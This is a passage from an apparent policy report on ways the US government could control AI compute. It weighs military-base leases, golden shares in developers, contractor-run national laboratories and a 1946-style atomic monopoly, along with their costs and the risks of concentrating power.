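The amendment would have given Congress much more information about the leasing program, but it placed its duties on the department rather than the tenant. The House Armed Services Committee rejected Democratic amendments on data centers that month, according to *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA* (Picon and Davidson, 2026). It is unclear whether Garamendi's amendment was among them.

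The committee did adopt a Republican condition. Representative Cory Mills of Florida proposed keeping Chinese components out of data centers on military bases, as Quesada (2026) reported in *Cory Mills Unveils Amendment Protecting Military Installations From Chinese Components*. A trade association of American circuit board makers, whose members would gain from the rule, praised him. The House passed the defense bill with the provision in July. The provision would bar companies leasing military land from installing equipment that contains certain circuit boards, advanced semiconductors and other parts that the Pentagon considers risky because of where they were made.

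The Army objected that the rule could jeopardize more than $1.3 billion in planned private investment, according to Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026). This is the best evidence so far that a security condition can drive tenants away, although the Army wants these projects and so has a reason to stress the risk. A developer could install the same parts on private land. Applying the rule to every large data center would remove private land's advantage but raise costs across the industry.

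The Senate's version of the 2027 defense bill, as published by the website Bill Sponsor, would also require a study of the local grid for certain long-term military leases. Congress was still working on the bill in early December 2026. An earlier defense act already requires the Defense Department to ensure that data centers on its bases account for energy and usage requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

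Some Democrats want to keep large AI data centers off federal land. In July 2026 Representative Rashida Tlaib of Michigan and five colleagues introduced the *No AI Data Centers on Federal Lands Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The bill would permanently ban these centers on federal land and require the removal of existing ones, according to *Rep. Tlaib introduces a bill to ban AI data centers* (Office of Rep. Rashida Tlaib, 2026). Tlaib had also drafted a defense bill amendment that would require agencies to order their lessees to remove such centers (House Rules Committee, 2026).

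AI Now Institute's *No Private Data Centers on Federal Land* proposes a ban that would also cover easements and the power plants and pipelines that serve private AI projects. A ban would protect the land and its neighbors from pollution, but it would give the government none of the four powers, because companies could build the same clusters on private land.

### A share or a veto in the company

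In 2025 the government acquired stakes in two large manufacturers. The deals show that its influence depends much more on the rights attached to its shares than on how many it owns.

In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded but not yet paid. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received an option to buy more shares if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip factories. The government can profit if Intel does well, but it cannot tell the company which chips to make.

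The government got far more control at US Steel and paid nothing for it. Japan's Nippon Steel needed federal approval to buy the company, and in June 2025 it gave the government one "golden share" as part of the deal. The share lets President Trump appoint one director and veto certain decisions, such as closing plants, moving the headquarters or cutting Nippon Steel's promised investment, according to The Republic's *Trump gets ‘golden share’ power in US Steel buyout*. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, reportedly after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told its chief executive that the government would use the veto.

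A golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto moving model weights abroad, selling the company or starting a training run above an agreed size. The veto would apply wherever the company trained, including on private land, which a ground lease cannot cover. A government director on the company's board could also learn about a planned run months before it began. But a veto can only block decisions, so it would not give the government computing power or make the company improve its security.

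Getting a company to agree is the harder problem. Nippon Steel accepted the share because the government could have blocked its purchase of U.S. Steel. An American developer on private land needs no comparable approval, so the government would have to wait until the company wanted something from it, such as a federal loan or clearance for a large foreign investor.

Golden shares are more common in Europe, and experts told S&P Global that this one was unprecedented. David Plotinsky, who used to lead the Justice Department's reviews of foreign investment, said it was not normal for the government to get shares in companies it reviews. When officials can demand a share in return for an approval, companies may reasonably worry that the approval depends on more than national security.

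The veto also belongs to one person for now. US Steel's charter requires the written consent of Trump or his representative while he is president, and passes the power to federal agencies only afterward, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, which is an argument for giving a president the veto, but they can judge his decisions more easily about a steel plant, whose closure everyone can see, than about a secret training run. A veto over AI would be safer with an agency that had to give Congress its reasons.

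### A government laboratory run by a contractor

The national laboratories already combine public ownership with private management. UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the research organization Battelle, runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Triad, which includes Battelle, Texas A&M University and the University of California, runs Los Alamos.

The government can discipline a contractor while keeping the laboratory open, as it has done at Los Alamos. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 until 2006. After a series of security lapses, DOE put the contract up for competition, and a group that included the university and the engineering company Bechtel won. In 2014 a drum of waste that the laboratory had packed incorrectly burst in an underground repository and released radiation. NNSA cut the contractor's fee for that year by about 90 percent,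 then held another competition, and Triad took over in 2018.

DOE has no comparable power at Portsmouth. No published term allows it to fine SB Energy for poor security, and it has no announced right to bring in a new operator while keeping the computers running.

The government could use the same arrangement for AI by buying a cluster and hiring a developer to run it. The contract could give the government ownership of the model's weights and the final say over training. AT&T did this kind of contract work as a public service when it ran the Sandia weapons laboratory without profit from 1949 to 1993, but an AI developer with private investors to repay would probably want a substantial fee.

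A more modest version already exists at Los Alamos, where OpenAI installed the weights of one of its models on the Venado supercomputer in 2025. The laboratory can guard that copy and decide who uses it. But OpenAI trained the model elsewhere and still owns it, so the government has no say over OpenAI's next model.

The main obstacle to a full-scale version is money. A campus like Paducah would cost roughly twice DOE's annual budget. IFP assumes computing hardware lasts about four years, so replacing Paducah's $70 billion of hardware would cost around $17.5 billion a year, not counting electricity or staff. By comparison, NNSA spends about $25 billion a year on the whole nuclear weapons complex.

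Pay is another difficulty. The laboratories use contractors partly because they can pay more than the civil service. But federal law limits how much of any one employee's pay the government will reimburse. The limit was $646,000 in 2024, and leading AI researchers can earn many times that. Agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The most complete form of public control would be a state monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the Atomic Energy Commission the sole owner of fissionable material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. Anyone else who held such material had to give it up for compensation. Private companies could mine uranium ore but needed a license to transfer it. The act also classified almost all information about making or using fissionable material unless the commission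 released it. It barred patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing the material.

Congress put the monopoly under five civilian commissioners, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He decided each year how much material to produce, and a joint committee of Congress had the right to full and current information about the commission's work.

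An AI version would probably control chips rather than model weights, because a huge cluster of chips is much harder to copy than weights are. Congress could forbid private ownership of clusters above a certain size and require existing owners to sell.

Taking ownership of AI data centers would cost far more than public ownership did in 1946, when the government had already built the plants itself. At Paducah's cost per IT gigawatt, the AI data centers in Epoch AI's database would be worth about $1.3 trillion. Compensation would be lower because some are abroad and many contain older, cheaper chips, but it would probably still be hundreds of billions of dollars.

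The nuclear monopoly also did not last. The 1954 act opened nuclear power to companies, and in 1964 Congress let them own the fuel. From then on the government relied mainly on licenses to control civilian nuclear power.

### Who wants public ownership of AI?

Several well-known proposals invoke the Manhattan Project without calling for a monopoly. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to develop AI as capable as humans, with the government funding AI and data center companies through long-term contracts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would take charge of advanced AI, but he thought it might do so through joint ventures or defense contracts.

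In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal propose something closer to the laboratory model. They want the government to build and run some of its own AI systems so that it does not depend on a few companies, which could still build theirs. AI Now Institute's fallback position is that public research institutions should own any data center on federal land. This goes further but covers only that land. The nearest equivalent to the 1946 act is a 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis to give a single multinational body the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI.

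The central argument for public ownership is that only an owner can decide what a cluster trains. Proponents say this choice affects everyone, because a model can help or harm people who never use it. They also say that a landlord or regulator can only forbid things, and so can't make a company spend its chips on, for example, defending hospitals from hackers rather than on a more profitable product. They conclude that if the public should decide what to train, it has to own the cluster.

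The second premise is too strong, because a customer can also decide what a company makes by paying for it, as the Defense Department does when it orders aircraft from factories it does not own. A regulator with enough authority can also stop dangerous work. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which was privately owned and on private land, to shut down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. Ownership still has an advantage when the government wants to direct a cluster every day, because an owner does not have to negotiate each change or foresee it in a contract.

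Supporters also expect better security. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes a hypothetical AI Manhattan Project that keeps its weights in fortress-like data centers. A single owner could impose that standard everywhere. But RAND notes that the ideas behind a model are much harder to contain than its weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The original Manhattan Project had the same weakness. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb in 1945 despite the guards and secrecy.

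### Cost, talent and power

The Trump administration would rather have private investors pay for AI campuses, as at Paducah. Investors, rather than taxpayers, then lose money if the technology changes or demand collapses. Advocates of public ownership can reply that the government could build just one cluster, borrow at lower rates than a company and rent out the spare capacity. That would reduce the cost but also make the government a competitor of the companies it is supposed to oversee.

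Attracting and keeping researchers is a particular problem for a government monopoly, because those who disliked working for the government would have no private employer to go to in the United States, and some might move abroad. The best counterexample is the Manhattan Project, which attracted many of the world's leading physicists at modest salaries. But that was during a world war, and many of them feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Researchers might feel the same urgency about AI in a crisis, but the government could not count on it in ordinary times.

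A national project might also alarm other countries. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American attempt to monopolize advanced AI could provoke China to sabotage it. Private companies could provoke the same reaction if they came close to a monopoly, but a government program would make it harder for the United States to deny that it was seeking one.

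The most serious objection to state ownership is that it would concentrate power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned that advanced AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a leader now needs to seize power. State ownership would put the most capable systems under one chain of command and remove the independent companies that might refuse an unlawful order or warn the public about it.

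Supporters of a public monopoly over AI can answer that private ownership also concentrates power, in unelected executives. They can also point to the safeguards Congress adopted for atomic energy in 1946, which divided authority between the president, a civilian commission and a congressional committee. But those safeguards depend on the president respecting them. In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without giving a cause, although the law lists the same three grounds for removal that protected the commissioners in 1946. Supporters would therefore need to explain what would stop a president from taking personal control of an AI monopoly.
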